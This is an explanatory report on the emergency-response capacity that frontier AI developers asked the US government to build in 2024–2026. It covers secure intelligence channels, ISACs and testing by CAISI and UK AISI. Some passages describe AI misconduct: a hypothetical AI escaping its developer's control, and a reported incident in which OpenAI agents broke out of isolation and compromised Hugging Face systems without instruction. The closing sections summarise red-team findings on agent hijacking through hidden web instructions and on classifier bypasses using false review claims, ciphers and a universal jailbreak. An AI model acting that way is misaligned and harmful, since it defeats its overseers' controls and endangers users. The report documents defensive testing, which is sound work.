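# What Frontier AI Developers Asked Governments to Build for AI Emergencies, 2024–2026

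## What is AI emergency capacity, and why did companies start asking for it?

AI emergency capacity is a government's ability to detect a dangerous development in artificial intelligence, quickly alert the people who can decide what to do, and respond. The dangers are severe and can move fast. They include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, a model breaking into computer networks that nobody told it to enter, and a thief copying a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model without its maker).

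Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold much of the knowledge about such dangers. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Between 2024 and 2026 they told governments, above all the US government, what to build to prepare for one of their own models becoming dangerous.

### Detection, escalation and response

In a hypothetical case, two biologists at an AI company are testing a model due for release in three weeks. They find that it can help people with ordinary laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen by coaching them through a step they previously couldn't complete. Noticing this is detection. It is hard because the biologists may not know whether the model's advice would work, and the knowledge needed to judge it may be classified. A government scientist with the right clearance and access to the model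 might settle the question in a day.

The next step is escalation, the path from the person who knows about the problem to a person with the authority to decide what to do. The biologists tell their manager, the manager tells the chief executive, and the chief executive contacts the government. This requires a named recipient, because a switchboard is no use, and a secure channel, because an ordinary email explaining how the model solves the hard step would itself be a leak. It also requires some agreement on what is serious enough to wake an official at night.

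Response is what people do after a problem is found. The company can hold the model back. A government can ask other developers whether their models do the same thing, warn the firms that sell synthetic DNA, find out whether a foreign intelligence service already has the model's weights, and start work on a treatment. A country can be good at one part of this process and very bad at the next. For example, testing does little good if the testers find the problem on Thursday and nobody with authority reads their message until Monday.

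In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US federal government would handle three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, an AI system that does AI research escapes its developer's control; in the second, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model; and in the third, users bypass a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons. They asked how officials would find out about each emergency, what officials could then do, and what was missing. They took this method from fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when.

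The stories rest on assumptions that researchers disagree about, such as that progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do AI research, or that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. Wasil and colleagues concede that some of the threats become considerably less likely if all their assumptions prove false. They claim only that the assumptions are plausible enough to prepare for.

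They use the verbs detect, prevent and respond, but their first story shows why escalation should be listed separately. Some employees at the fictional company expect its leaders to let the new system do dangerous research unsupervised. These employees could be valuable whistleblowers, but they don't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. So the government still doesn't know about the danger, even though employees have detected it.

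Several of the paper's ten recommendations address this gap. They call for a hotline whose staff can recognize an AI emergency, a unit that forecasts dangerous capabilities and alerts national security advisors, and a clearer division of duties among agencies. To detect emergencies, Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to interview developers' employees regularly and to have auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. To respond to them, they wanted regular drills and written plans for particular scenarios, with triggers that officials set in advance. They also wanted model weights protected before an emergency, because a government can do much less once someone has stolen a model.

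Another proposal from mid-2024, coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, focused on how warnings get from companies to the government. It borrowed from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. A dual-use capability here is one that poses a serious security risk but may also serve defense, such as skill at finding holes in software. A "finder", usually a developer or an outside researcher, reports a worrying capability to a coordinator in government, the contact that the chief executive in the invented case lacked. The coordinator passes the serious reports to "defenders", the agencies that can act on them, to give them as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

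The scheme would have added to an existing reporting duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of the largest models to share certain safety-test results with the federal government. After President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, developers shared information about their models with federal officials largely by voluntary agreement.

### The public bodies

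Five agencies recur in the companies' requests.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models for national-security risks. Until 2025 its name was the US AI Safety Institute.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent, develops technical standards and methods of measurement.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
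- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure defend theirs.
- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. It was the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

No American body on this list is responsible for the whole process from detection to response. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), assigned the work on frontier models jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials. The NSA's director decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention CAISI. Wasil and colleagues had asked for clearer delegation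 two years earlier, and the order does not seem to fully provide it.

### What the companies wrote, and what it can prove

The evidence for what developers wanted comes mostly from documents they published themselves. Many are replies to official requests for information, in which an agency publishes questions and anyone may answer. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), an early example sent to a Commerce Department agency, had a section on registration and licensing for highly capable models. The most useful batch dates from March 2025, when companies and research groups told the White House what they wanted in its coming AI Action Plan. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, compared the replies. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with a single "front door" to the federal government, while Anthropic wanted to keep the US AI Safety Institute and establish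 it in law. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, came closest to proposing an emergency drill, with realistic simulations in which developers would have to respond to AI-driven threats.

Companies also write letters on particular bills. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators made many of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He vetoed it that September.

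Testimony to legislators gives less institutional detail but is sometimes blunter about the danger. For example, Wasil and colleagues cite 2023 testimony in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate committee that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. Policy blueprints give the most detail. The two most important are OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, both from June 2026.

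All of these are recommendations to government, which differ from a company's promises about its own conduct. The same company often publishes both on the same subject. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a document, required by a new California law, SB 53, on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its own models. Six months later, it set out in its framework what the law should require of every large developer. A voluntary promise mainly constrains the company that makes it, and the company can usually revise it. If legislators adopt a recommendation, competitors are bound too, and the state can enforce it. Testing agreements fall between the two, since a developer offers access to its models and an agency accepts terms in return.

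Published documents also miss much of companies' influence, because bargaining happens in calls and meetings that outsiders learn about secondhand, if at all. The 2026 executive order is an example. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after it had invited top AI executives. That draft would have let the government have a new model for up to 90 days before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order set the limit at 30 days.

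AI companies and their executives also donate to political groups. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to federal filings cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Anthropic has announced a donation to Public First Action, a political group, and used the announcement to argue for its framework.

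Companies also tailor their requests to the government in power. In March 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* described top AI companies as having moved from "begging for regulation" to talking confidently about growth and beating China. A published request is therefore good evidence of what a company was willing to ask for publicly at the time, but weaker evidence of what it wanted most.

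### From voluntary partnership towards mandatory rules

Some of the companies' reasons for turning to the state are hard to dispute. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint listed capabilities that no private company can replicate: access to classified intelligence, expertise in defense against biological and other weapons, secure computing environments, and the ability to coordinate with international partners. The biologists in the invented case lack most of these. Part of Anthropic's argument was that disease surveillance, stockpiles and response capacity take years to build and "cannot be stood up in a ...".

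According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. The incident cannot explain why companies began asking for emergency capacity, because the main requests are older, but it probably explains some of the later urgency. Public opinion may also explain some of it. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

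Over the same period, the requests became firmer. The early arrangements were voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with its successor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Meanwhile, the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) had given agencies tasks that included planning how to respond to AI incidents.

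By June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted Congress to make testing compulsory. Anthropic called for this on 10 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). On 9 September OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who had explained the company's strategy to Axios eighteen months earlier, asked for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

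| Date | Text | Kind of document | Duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2024 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 | Letters on a bill | Binding under the bill, which the governor vetoed |
| August 2024 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | Testing agreements | Voluntary |
| March 2025 | Replies on the AI Action Plan, which Just Security compared | Replies to a request for information | OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership |
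| 23 July 2025 | US federal government, AI Action Plan | Government program | Mainly tasks for agencies |
| May 2026 | Google's, Microsoft's and xAI's agreements with CAISI | Testing agreements | Voluntary |
| 2 June 2026 | White House, Executive Order 14409 | Presidential order | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
| 2 June 2026 | OpenAI, federal blueprint | Policy blueprint | Mandatory evaluation before release, once CAISI is ready |
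| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic, Advanced AI Framework | Policy blueprint | Mandatory testing and outside review, with options for blocking a model |
| 9 September 2026 | Lehane, statement for OpenAI | Policy statement | Mandatory national requirements |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Joint commitments | Voluntary |

Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) has a fair headline if the starting point is March 2025. The change looks less sudden against OpenAI's longer record, because the company had discussed licensing in 2023 and asked for compulsory evaluations in June 2026, three months before the supposed U-turn. States had also passed binding rules without waiting for Congress. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI's blueprint treats it and laws from New York and Illinois as the foundation for a federal law. A developer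 that already has to satisfy several states gives up less by asking for a national mandate than it would have in 2024.

The White House moved more slowly than the companies. The June order explicitly states that its frontier-model section authorizes no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Six AI firms signed the Accord of 29 September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump called it "almost like a constitution, in a way", but the signatories' commitments are voluntary. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress to impose mandatory duties on companies.

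## What secure channels to intelligence agencies did developers ask for?

Anthropic made the most detailed request for a secure channel in its March 2025 submission on the planned AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to set up classified and unclassified lines of communication between American frontier labs and the US intelligence community, which includes the NSA and the CIA. It modeled these on information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which companies in a sector exchange warnings with each other and with the government. Water, finance and healthcare each have an ISAC, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A bank that finds new malware can send a sample to the finance ISAC, which warns other banks, usually without identifying the victim.

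Anthropic also wanted frontier companies and intelligence agencies to monitor adversaries' AI capabilities together, along with partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It asked for faster security clearances for people in the industry and for intelligence collection on adversaries' AI development to become a top priority. Its main reason was that model weights could be stolen. US export controls keep advanced chips from China to limit the computing power Chinese developers have for training. Someone who steals a trained model's weights gets the result of that computing without needing the chips, so Anthropic argued that the loss of even one frontier model could significantly harm the export-control regime.

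A week later, Lehane (2025) replied for OpenAI and proposed that the Commerce Department oversee the "front door" to government, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute. The government would give companies classified intelligence about threats that frontier models make worse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and about threats from hostile states, such as Chinese economic espionage. It would also strongly protect any information the companies shared. Lehane tied the arrangement to relief from state AI laws.

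Anthropic wanted a direct channel to the intelligence agencies, while OpenAI proposed that companies go through the civilian Commerce Department. A single point of contact is easier for a small company to find, and companies wouldn't have to work out which of a dozen agencies to call. But the Commerce Department would have to pass on urgent warnings, which would take time. OpenAI's proposal doesn't mention clearances by name, although classified intelligence is of little use to a company where nobody holds a clearance.

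Other replies were vaguer, including one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members in March 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Response* (2025) asks the government to keep coordinating across national security agencies "to facilitate information-sharing", which could mean sharing among the agencies but not with companies. The Forum asked for neither clearances nor a classified channel, even though Anthropic had asked for both eight days earlier. Every member has to accept a joint reply, so this one is weak evidence of what Amazon, Meta or Microsoft wanted individually, and no evidence of what xAI wanted, since it was not a member.

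Google (2025) gave the subject one sentence, in a passage on critical infrastructure. It wrote that more threat sharing with industry would help identify and disrupt both threats to AI systems and hostile actors' use of AI, but it named no agency or secure network. Even a detailed request competed with many others for officials' attention, since the government's public archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 responses.

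### How a secret warning reaches a company

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which officers of a foreign intelligence service discuss a contractor who can log in to an American developer's servers. The messages include the internet address of a machine the officers have set up to receive the model's weights. The NSA wants to warn the company, but the NSA's report is secret because it would reveal which of the foreign service's communications the Americans can intercept.

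The NSA first needs someone at the company who is allowed to read the report. Under US rules, that person must have a clearance (an official finding, after a background investigation, that they can be trusted with secrets), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. Investigations often take months, so applying on the day of the warning is too late. This delay is the practical argument for Anthropic's request about clearances. If the head of security has a clearance and the chief executive doesn't, only the head of security can read the report. The government can grant temporary access in an emergency, but someone must have arranged that beforehand.

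The head of security also needs somewhere to read the intelligence. People may read the most sensitive material only in approved rooms that are protected against eavesdropping and where phones are banned. A company can build such a room and apply for permission to hold classified material there, but this is slow and expensive. Otherwise, its staff must travel to a government office.

When she returns to work, she can't repeat, paraphrase or hint at the secret parts to colleagues who aren't allowed to know them. For this reason agencies often write a second, unclassified version of a report for wider use, called a tearline because it used to sit below a line where the reader could tear the page. Here the tearline might contain only the address of the receiving machine and advice to reset contractors' passwords, leaving out the intercepted messages and perhaps the name of the foreign service.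 Her engineers can block the address and search their logs without knowing how anyone learned of it. If the NSA has not written a tearline, she should ask for one before acting, since a sudden and oddly precise change in the company's defenses could reveal to the spies that someone is listening.

The company then has information for the government. Its engineers find that two nights ago the contractor's account copied part of the weights to a server that doesn't normally hold them. This finding comes from the company's own logs, so it isn't classified. The engineers can send it through an unclassified channel, as long as the channel is secure and the receiving agency protects trade secrets. The NSA learns that the operation is further along than it had inferred from the intercepts. An ISAC can pass the address to other developers, who may find the same machine in their own logs.

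How quickly a warning must reach a company's engineers depends partly on the company's own security. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief can copy in under three hours at 100 megabytes per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic from those servers to one megabyte per second, copying the model takes about eleven and a half days. A warning that takes a week to get from the analyst to the engineers would arrive in time to stop only the slower theft. Anthropic also asked for security improvements, including new NIST standards for the computer clusters that train and run models, and technical standards for encryption that protects weights even while a model is running.

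### Spies, misuse and the company's own model

The state can use a channel to warn a company about spies. A company can also use one to warn the state that somebody is misusing its model, for example when its staff notice requests for help with malicious software from accounts linked to a foreign military, or that the model itself is dangerous, as the biologists in the invented case needed to do. The replies of March 2025 use phrases like "threat intelligence" and "national security risks" to cover all these warnings, although they have different requirements.

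Governments mostly warn companies about spies, and the companies are glad to be told. When the concern is misuse, it is mostly the company that warns the government, which may be able to find out who is behind the accounts. Neither kind of warning is very awkward for the company, but a warning about its own model is, because it may delay a product or start an investigation. That warning also needs a different recipient, since an analyst who follows foreign hackers may not know how to assess a report that a model can coach a novice through a difficult step in virology.

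Anthropic's requests clearly covered spying and misuse. It wanted the channels to carry both conventional cyber intelligence and observations of "malicious use of models, especially by foreign actors". For dangerous capabilities, it relied on government testing. The closest its list of security requests came to a warning about its own models was a proposal that the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence study what it might take to keep control of highly agentic models, which act on their own over long tasks.

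OpenAI wanted the government to "stay informed about AI risks as well as cutting-edge capabilities". That is broad enough to include a company reporting problems with its own model, but reporting would be voluntary, and the proposal sets no threshold for when a company should do it.

| Reply, March 2025 | Warning the company about spies | Warning the state about misuse | Warning the state about the company's own model |
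|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, through classified and unclassified channels | Yes, especially misuse by foreign actors | No channel; government testing instead |
| Lehane, for OpenAI | Yes, with classified intelligence on espionage | Possible through the front door, but not spelled out | Possible through the front door, but not spelled out |
| Google, sentence on threat sharing | Yes, without details | Yes, without details | Not covered |
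| Frontier Model Forum | Unclear | Unclear | No channel; voluntary government testing |

Developers asked most precisely for warnings that protect their own property, and least precisely for a way to report bad news about their products. This is probably partly because the pattern suits them, and partly because they could copy the form of existing ISACs, while no comparable institution existed for reporting a dangerous capability. The lack of such an institution doesn't fully excuse the omission, because the coordinated-disclosure proposal of 2024 had already described how such reports could work.

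*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts how Anthropic slowed the release of its model Mythos 5 in spring 2026 because it judged the model's cyber abilities hazardous. People at the developer were the first to understand the danger, and there was no spying or misuse for an intelligence agency to discover. Hersman used the case to argue for an AI threat fusion center, an office where analysts from different agencies pool what they know. She was still proposing one in July 2026, sixteen months after the companies' requests, which suggests that the existing arrangements were inadequate.

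### What the government built

A voluntary route for sharing unclassified reports existed before the companies made their requests. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on how AI providers, developers and adopters could share information about incidents. This guidance did not cover classified intelligence.

The Action Plan of July 2025 took up the ISAC idea but changed its purpose. It assigned the Department of Homeland Security to establish an AI-ISAC, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, to share AI-security threat information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". The AI-ISAC would mainly serve the hospitals, banks and utilities that AI-enabled attackers might target, whereas Anthropic had asked for a channel between laboratories and intelligence agencies. Two other items came closer to that request. One directed the Pentagon, Homeland Security, CAISI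 and intelligence agencies to help developers protect themselves against hackers and disloyal insiders. The other directed a group of agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. None of these items provided for a classified channel or quicker clearances. In its published reaction, Anthropic said it was pleased that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, but it did not mention the AI-ISAC.

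In February 2026 the center was still only a proposal. Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, called it "a pre-decisional memo" with a couple of options under consideration, and told reporters that he didn't know of a timeline, Nextgov reported. At the same event he said he wanted to "get that relationship right" with industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One worry was that the center would duplicate existing ones. The IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's own center, had already argued for using existing bodies in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It has an interest in that answer, but it also has a point, because trust between members takes years to build and a new center would start with none. In October 2025 another body calling itself the AI-ISAC announced its opening at Kennedy Space Center, in *Artificial Intelligence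 Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*. It appears to be separate from the government's plan.

The government then focused on a narrower project, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In the June 2026 executive order, the White House gave the Treasury 30 days to form it in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let attackers into a program, and AI models had become very good at finding them. The clearinghouse was to keep different teams from scanning the same software, verify reported flaws, and decide which to fix first. Developers and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily.

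The White House (2026) announced the resulting clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in mid-July and said it had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but can't order a company to make them. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, and noted that the administration had not specified who would run the clearinghouse from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, though The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it in the Treasury. The experts Geller consulted a month later for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but they expected some help with deciding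 what to patch first.

Gold Eagle helps when a model finds a vulnerability in a hospital's software. It does little for a developer with a spy on its staff, and nothing for one whose model can help make a pathogen. Neither the order nor the July announcement mentions the AI-ISAC, which suggests that the earlier plan had become a lower priority.

The order did create one channel for classified information to reach developers. The NSA and other agencies were to assess models' cyber abilities through a secret process and share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". This is the reverse of the biologists' problem, because the government would be warning a company about its own model. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised developers to obtain or maintain clearances so that their staff could take part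 in classified evaluations, but the order doesn't provide for faster clearances.

Two later developments could affect whether the AI-ISAC is revived. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August 2026 report that urged the government to make that designation, with CISA as the sector's lead agency. Developers would then have a claim on federal security services and the same formal status as the sectors whose ISACs Anthropic wanted to copy. But CISA's position looked weaker by the autumn. The White House had left it out of public discussion of its new AI task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

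Meanwhile, the legal basis for unclassified sharing was uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with each other or with the government. On 12 November 2026, as the law neared its expiry date, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Even if Congress renews the law, it covers only cyber threats, so it probably wouldn't protect a company reporting that its model had learned dangerous biology.

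### What the companies built for themselves

Developers connected with each other without waiting for the government to arrange it. In March 2025, the month it replied on the Action Plan, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The last category matters most here because a company that finds a worrying ability in its own model can ask its rivals whether theirs have it too. Neither the AI-ISAC plan nor Gold Eagle was designed for that. The exchange has large gaps, though. It includes only members and gives officials no right to hear what the companies learn, and antitrust law limits what competitors can safely discuss.

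Existing ISACs offer another route. In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC to explore how AI can help state and local governments defend their networks. OpenAI supplies defensive technology for the pilot, so the pilot doesn't give it a channel for reporting problems with its own models.

Distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, is the hardest threat to fit into any of these channels. Developers do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In a distillation attack, a competitor opens many accounts under false names, asks the target model a huge number of questions and trains on the replies. The competitor never accesses the weights, but may still end up with a model that has some of the original's abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused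 three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

In an attack like this, the attacker questions the model without breaking in or exploiting a software flaw. Each question may look ordinary, so the evidence is a pattern of similar prompts from many accounts, perhaps with shared payment details. A company that spots the pattern can close the accounts, but the attacker can then move to a rival's model. The quickest useful warning therefore goes from company to company, and the Forum's exchange suits this better than a classified network. The government would mainly help by working out who owns the accounts.

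Anthropic's March 2025 request mentioned malicious use by foreign actors, which was broad enough to include distillation. One stated aim of the June 2026 order is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but its clearinghouse handles software vulnerabilities, and its section on crime concentrates on people who use AI to break into computers. A developer with evidence of distillation can still call an official, but the order doesn't specify which one.

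### Secrecy and who can check it

A serious objection to these channels is that their secrecy shuts out Congress and the public. Outsiders can't tell whether a company gave a warning, whether it exaggerated a foreign threat to win tighter export controls on its competitors, or whether officials read the warning and did nothing. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep Congress's intelligence committees informed, but much of the government's work on frontier AI is done in the Commerce Department and the Treasury, which answer mainly to other committees. OpenAI's request for strong protection of company information would add commercial secrecy to state secrecy. Employees could also be worse off, because an engineer with a security clearance who believes the government is ignoring a danger can't take the classified part of the story to a newspaper.

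The argument for confidentiality is that publishing the information would often defeat the purpose of sharing it. If the NSA publishes an intercept, the foreign intelligence service changes its communications. If biologists publish a step that a model taught them, more people can make the pathogen. Companies that expect to read their warnings in the press will probably send fewer of them, which would leave the government knowing less without telling the public anything more.

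This is a convincing reason to keep the contents of a warning secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold how many warnings companies sent, what broad kinds of danger they concerned and how long officials took to respond. The government could publish that information every year without helping spies, and show the full reports to cleared members of the relevant committees.

Once the danger has passed, a developer could also publish a summary of what it reported over a classified channel. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a developer's finding about its own model doesn't normally become classified when an employee reports it over a secure line. Nuclear weapons design is the main exception. Neither Anthropic's requests on laboratory security nor OpenAI's front-door proposal includes such reporting to Congress or the public.

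## Who did developers want to test their models for national-security risks?

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted the government to help find national-security risks in their models, and both looked mainly to the US AI Safety Institute, the civilian body that became CAISI. In June 2026 the White House instead assigned the NSA to decide which models need a review. On the same day, OpenAI proposed a law that would require an evaluation by CAISI, although CAISI was very small and short of money.

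### The voluntary agreements

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two testing agreements in August 2024. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), Anthropic and OpenAI would each give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and work with it to measure and reduce risks. Access before release matters most because the company can still fix problems before customers encounter them.

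The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which aren't legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). A company could therefore hand over a model late without breaking the law. Each company also still decided when to release its models and which of the institute's suggestions to adopt.

In December 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published joint test results for o1, an OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. It solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, while the best model they compared it with solved 35%. The tests were a useful independent check, but OpenAI could have run the same public exercises itself.

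Three months later, Anthropic asked the Trump administration to preserve the institute and go beyond this kind of test. It wanted NIST to write national-security evaluations with the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and draw up a protocol for running them systematically. It also asked for a government team with technical and national-security expertise, and for classified computing for the work.

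Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful model quickly, whether American or foreign. Its example was R1, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. In Anthropic's own tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it had a reason to publicize this result. But a voluntary agreement with American companies would do nothing about a model like R1.

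Anthropic thought developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical national-security risks. It thought the government first needed the means to gather that evidence, so it did not yet ask for compulsory tests. But Anthropic already had some of this evidence. In the same submission, it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that exercises with the US and British institutes had confirmed this.

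OpenAI was firmer about keeping participation optional. Its reply (Lehane, 2025) proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" (quoted in Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*) and that participants get relief from some state laws. The weakness is that a developer with something to hide can stay away, but companies probably share unreleased models and internal details more freely with a partner than with a regulator who might use them in a lawsuit.

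### What a government can test that a company can't

Some of the most important test questions are secret. Nuclear weapons design is secret no matter who writes it down, so a company can't hire a few physicists to write an exam and answer key. Much less of biology is classified, but government laboratories know things about past weapons programs that no company's biologists can look up, including which steps those programs failed at.

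Suppose the two biologists' company asks CAISI whether its model can coach a novice through the difficult step. The company sends one version of the model with its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, and another with them reduced or removed. Developers frequently give CAISI models of the second kind, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers use that version to learn what someone could get by stealing the model's weights or finding a way around its refusals, and the normal version to learn what an ordinary customer could get.

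If government scientists typed classified questions into a service on the company's servers, the questions would end up in the company's logs, where engineers without clearances could read them. So the government needs computers in a secure facility that are powerful enough to run a frontier model. This is why both Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 asked for classified computing. The company also has to put a copy of its model's weights in that facility, which creates one more place from which a spy could steal them.

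Virologists with security clearances ask the stripped version 60 questions about the difficult step. Suppose it gets 45 right, while experienced scientists working without it average 30. That would suggest the biologists were right to worry, but it wouldn't prove that a novice with the model would succeed in a laboratory. The government might test that with a supervised trial in which novices attempt the same technique on a harmless organism.

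Next the scientists try to trick the normal version into answering. Suppose all 60 attempts fail. As a rule of thumb, after n attempts with no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3/60, or 5%, which isn't reassuring if the model has millions of users. To show that fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the scientists would need about 3,000 failures in a row, and even that assumes real attackers are no cleverer than the testers. Good testing therefore takes both time and skilled people.

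At the end, company staff without clearances get only an unclassified summary, called a tearline, perhaps with advice to block a certain kind of request. Anthropic has done something similar with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. The agency's experts turned secret knowledge into a list of warning signs that Anthropic was allowed to hold, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. In early tests that Anthropic described in August 2025, the filter distinguished these from harmless ones with about 96% accuracy.

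### What CAISI and UK AISI found

In September 2025 CAISI disclosed that, working with UK AISI, it had found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) left the details to the companies' own posts.

OpenAI's post described tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. CAISI's team had early access, which helped them understand how the system worked, and then attacked the released product. They found two new software vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless because of other protections. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under some conditions, an attacker could take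 control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

UK AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers versions of the models that didn't refuse requests, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and the internal reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. The testers sent more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, retraining filters and changing its enforcement.

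Anthropic had the two institutes attack its constitutional classifiers, the filters that screen conversations with Claude for help with weapons. Testers got past early versions by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the request, and by writing harmful questions in cipher. They also developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many forbidden questions. Anthropic says it restructured the safeguards in response, because patching that one method wouldn't have been enough.

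This is good evidence that outside testers find problems developers miss, even though the companies wrote the accounts and chose what to include. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, because CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent when customers were already using it. Most of this work depended on skilled attackers with unusually deep access rather than on state secrets, so a private firm could do it too.

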